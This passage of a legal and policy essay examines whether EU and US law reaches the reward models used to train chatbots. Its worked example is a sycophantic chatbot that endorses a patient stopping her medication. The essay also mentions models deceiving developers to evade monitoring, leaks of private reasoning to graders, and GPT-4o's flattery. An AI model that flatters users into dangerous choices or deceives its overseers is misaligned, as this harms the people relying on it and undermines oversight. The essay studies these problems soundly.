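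Latvijas Banka gives the wrong legal date but is roughly right about the practical effect, because the two articles apply to almost no systems yet. They bind providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define "high-risk" are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which has not started to apply. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before Chapter III applies, unless their design changes significantly from that date on. A chatbot launched today is therefore outside both articles for now.

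The wording is slightly open to argument because Article 111 refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", but parts of that chapter take effect at different times. To enforce Article 73 now, a regulator would still have to explain how a system can be high-risk before the definition of high-risk applies.

The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. The guidance will include a voluntary template. The original Act told the Commission to impose a binding one, but lawmakers dropped this so that providers could fit the plan to their own organisation. A provider can therefore decide whether its plan covers reward signals or only complaints and usage data.

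### What happens after an incident

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a probable link between the system and the incident, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

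The patient's stroke is clearly serious harm to health, and "indirectly" seems broad enough to include advice that she chose to follow. But if the chatbot is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The company would report the stroke under the EU's separate rules for medical devices, so a regulator would still be alerted, but not through the AI Act's incident system.

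After reporting, the provider has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could hide the cause, the provider must tell the authorities first. The company should therefore save an untouched copy of the chatbot before retraining it, which it would also need for a rollback.

Article 73 does not expressly require the company to trace the fault to a reward signal. The company might satisfy a regulator by instructing the chatbot not to endorse stopping medication, much as OpenAI told Codex not to mention goblins. The lab would then never hear about the stroke, and other companies would keep training chatbots with the same reward model.

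### Suppliers and the open-source exemption

The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI model, tool, service, component or process used in that system. The agreement has to specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

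A recital to the original Act mentions suppliers who help with model training, so the paid labelling firm is probably covered. The lab is probably exempt, because the rule does not apply to tools and components that a supplier makes public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, while a reward model only outputs a score. A grader does the same job using a general-purpose model, so the supplier of that model could not rely on the exemption.

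The exemption protects volunteers and researchers who have no contract with the people who use their work. But in the example, it also exempts the party that could most easily have tested for the bonus. A sensible compromise would keep the exemption but expect publishers to list the faults they have found, which would take them little effort.

### When the clinic becomes the provider

A deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a company sells its chatbot as a general assistant and a clinic sets it up to advise patients on their medicines. The clinic has probably changed the chatbot's purpose. If so, it would have to meet all of a provider's duties.

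The company must normally help the clinic by supplying documentation, giving it targeted technical access for testing, and disclosing "known limitations and failure modes". That last duty covers a flattery problem only if the company knows about it, so a company that tests less has less to disclose.

The company can also avoid having to help by clearly stating that customers may not turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of service may be enough to leave the clinic with all the duties but without the company's information. This is fair if the clinic ignored a prominent warning, but harder to defend if the company knows that many clinics use the chatbot this way and keeps selling to them.

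A *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Retraining the chatbot with a new reward model could qualify, but only if it affects the chatbot's compliance or purpose. As with the FDA's change control plans, a provider can avoid repeating the assessment by describing and testing its changes in advance. The Commission is still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to IPEX, an information exchange for EU parliaments.

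### What the model is designed to optimise for

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, come closest to covering reward models. Enforcement began a year later, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* requires providers to document how they trained the model, why they made their main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". They must also describe their data and how they looked for biases in it. If the model is powerful enough to pose a *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, they must add details of its evaluation, alignment and fine-tuning where applicable.

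The annex does not specify how much detail a provider should give when answering the question about optimisation. A provider might write that it optimises for helpful and harmless answers, which is true of almost every chatbot and useless for finding a fault. Or it might list every reward signal, with its weight and known biases, as a Reward Report would.

Few people will see this documentation, because providers give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, when the office asks for it (European Commission, *General FAQ*). The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the separate information for companies that build on a model, and that list does not include what the model is optimised for. A clinic or its supplier would have to ask, and might not get an answer.

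The company in the example might not have to provide the documentation, because it started from somebody else's model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company that modifies a model becomes a general-purpose provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training with a reward model often uses much less. If the company's training fell below that threshold, the original developer's documentation would describe the model before it began to flatter users, and nobody would have to document the training that caused the change.

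When the same company builds both the language model and the chatbot, the AI Office has stronger powers. It can inspect the company's offices, question its staff, and order it to explain its systems and keep relevant documents, which could easily include reward logs. These powers do not extend to medical devices and other regulated products, which national authorities supervise.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents under Article 55. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not address this duty.

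### An internal reward model under the Act

A reward model that its developer never releases is outside most of these rules. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model reaches the market, and training a chatbot is development. Once the chatbot is on the market, the duties apply to the chatbot rather than to the reward model used to train it.

One could argue that a company that runs its reward model every day has put it into service, because "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for one's own use in the EU. Even if a court agreed, and also accepted that the reward model was a system, little would change, because rating answers is not a high-risk use.

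Whether a reward model counts as high-risk therefore depends more on how it is released than on its weights. If an exam board used the model to mark students' essays, the model would be part of a high-risk system. Using the same model to train a chatbot that tutors a million students would not make the reward model high-risk, although the chatbot might be.

### Compensation for the patient

The AI Act provides for penalties against companies but does not itself provide compensation for the patient. The patient may be able to claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for injury from a defective product even if they were not careless. The directive covers software as a product and includes medically recognised psychological harm as injury. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market after that date.

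| Party | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Labelling firm | Probably not liable, because preference data is information and not a product |
| Lab | Not liable if it published the reward model outside any commercial activity |
| Company | Liable as manufacturer if the chatbot is defective and caused the stroke |
| Clinic | Usually liable only under national negligence law, unless it substantially modified the chatbot |

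A manufacturer is also liable for a defective component it supplied, but only if the component is integrated into the product or connected to it. A reward model that picks the best of 16 drafts while the patient waits would qualify. One that was only used to train the chatbot probably would not, because it shapes the product without being part of it, like a mould in a factory. This makes little difference to the patient, who can still claim against the company for the finished product. It matters more to the lab's commercial competitors, who can sell reward models for training with little risk of a claim.

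Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it first sold the product. It can no longer do so if the defect comes from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. So if an update made a sound chatbot start flattering its users, the manufacturer could not defend itself by showing that the chatbot was sound when first sold.

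The hardest question is whether bad advice makes software defective. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who was injured after following advice in an Austrian newspaper. The paper had said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper.

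A company could argue that its chatbot's answers are like the newspaper's column. The patient could reply that the new directive covers software, and that this software's function is to produce answers. Her argument seems stronger, because a chatbot that systematically praises dangerous plans has a fault in how it works and not just one wrong sentence, but she can't be sure of winning until courts decide.

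She would also have to show that the chatbot caused the stroke. If her claim is plausible, the directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. Her lawyers might then see the scores for flattering answers, if the company kept them. If the company refuses to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the company can try to rebut this. A judge can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely.

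### Suing the vendor in the United States

*Mobley v. Workday* is the best-known US test of whether someone can sue the supplier of a scorer instead of the organisation that used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday in federal court in California, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

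Workday argued that employers make the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' *agent*. Under that theory, Workday could also be liable if employers had delegated to it part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates. She dismissed the theory that Workday was an employment agency.

In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Workday had told the court that its software was involved in 1.1 billion rejections, so the group could be very large. By the end of 2025 the court had decided who could sue and on what legal theory, but not whether the software had discriminated.

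The agency theory applies to a scorer that makes decisions about people on someone else's behalf. It might apply to the chatbot company if a clinic had delegated patient screening to it and an anti-discrimination law covered the screening. It would not apply to the lab, which did no work for the clinic, or to an internal reward model, which scores answers and never rejects anyone. A reward model could still be relevant evidence if a vendor had used it to train a hiring tool.

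### Incident reports under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of *frontier models*, which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

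- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk leads to harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with making a biological weapon. One patient's stroke after bad advice does not qualify. Even if flattery injured 100 patients at different clinics, the injuries would probably count as separate incidents, and the law does not list flattery as a relevant kind of conduct.

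An internal reward model would rarely count as a frontier model, because the law requires frontier models to have "generality of output" and a reward model outputs a number. It could contribute to a reportable incident by teaching a frontier model to deceive. The leaks of private reasoning to graders would not have been reportable on their own, although they may have weakened the evidence that developers need to detect such deception. The law is meant to warn of disasters, not to catch ordinary faults in reward signals.

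### Should the law reach the scorer?

None of these laws requires anyone to test a reward model that a company uses only in training. There are good reasons to leave it that way and regulate only the trained model's behaviour.

When a chatbot harms people, it does so through its answers, whatever produced them. A rule about answers treats all developers alike, whether they train with reward models, graders, unit tests or some future method. If the rule covered reward models instead, it would soon be out of date, and companies could avoid it by renaming or rearranging their reward signals. It could also waste effort on harmless faults, such as giving higher scores to triple spaces, or on a bias that another signal cancels out. Outsiders can also test a chatbot without access to trade secrets. A simple test of answers would have caught GPT-4o's flattery if OpenAI had run one before launch.

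The first argument for laws that reach the scorer is that a chatbot's answers may not reveal some faults, such as graders' access to private reasoning. Behavioural tests are also poor at finding rare faults, and the 52-bias exercise showed how much an auditor can miss by only talking to a model.

Another reason to examine the reward model itself is that doing so helps developers repair faults. OpenAI could see that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins in its answers, but had to examine its reward signals to find out why. When a reward model is published, one fault can spread to dozens of chatbots, and each maker sees only the effects on its own.

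Defenders of behaviour-only rules can argue that making companies pay for harm already gives them an incentive to trace faults, though this depends on victims being able to prove what happened. The incentive is weaker for flattery, because most people never realise that a chatbot influenced them, and each injury looks like a personal mistake.

On balance, behaviour is the better basis for bans, fines and compensation. Requiring approval for every reward model would be excessive, since developers change them often and many faults never reach a user. But a regulator investigating a harmful chatbot should be able to see the reward signals that trained it, so developers should have a duty to keep those records. In the example, the regulator could prove that the chatbot flatters patients with access to the chatbot alone, but it would need to know which reward model was used in training before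 it could warn other companies that had downloaded the same one.
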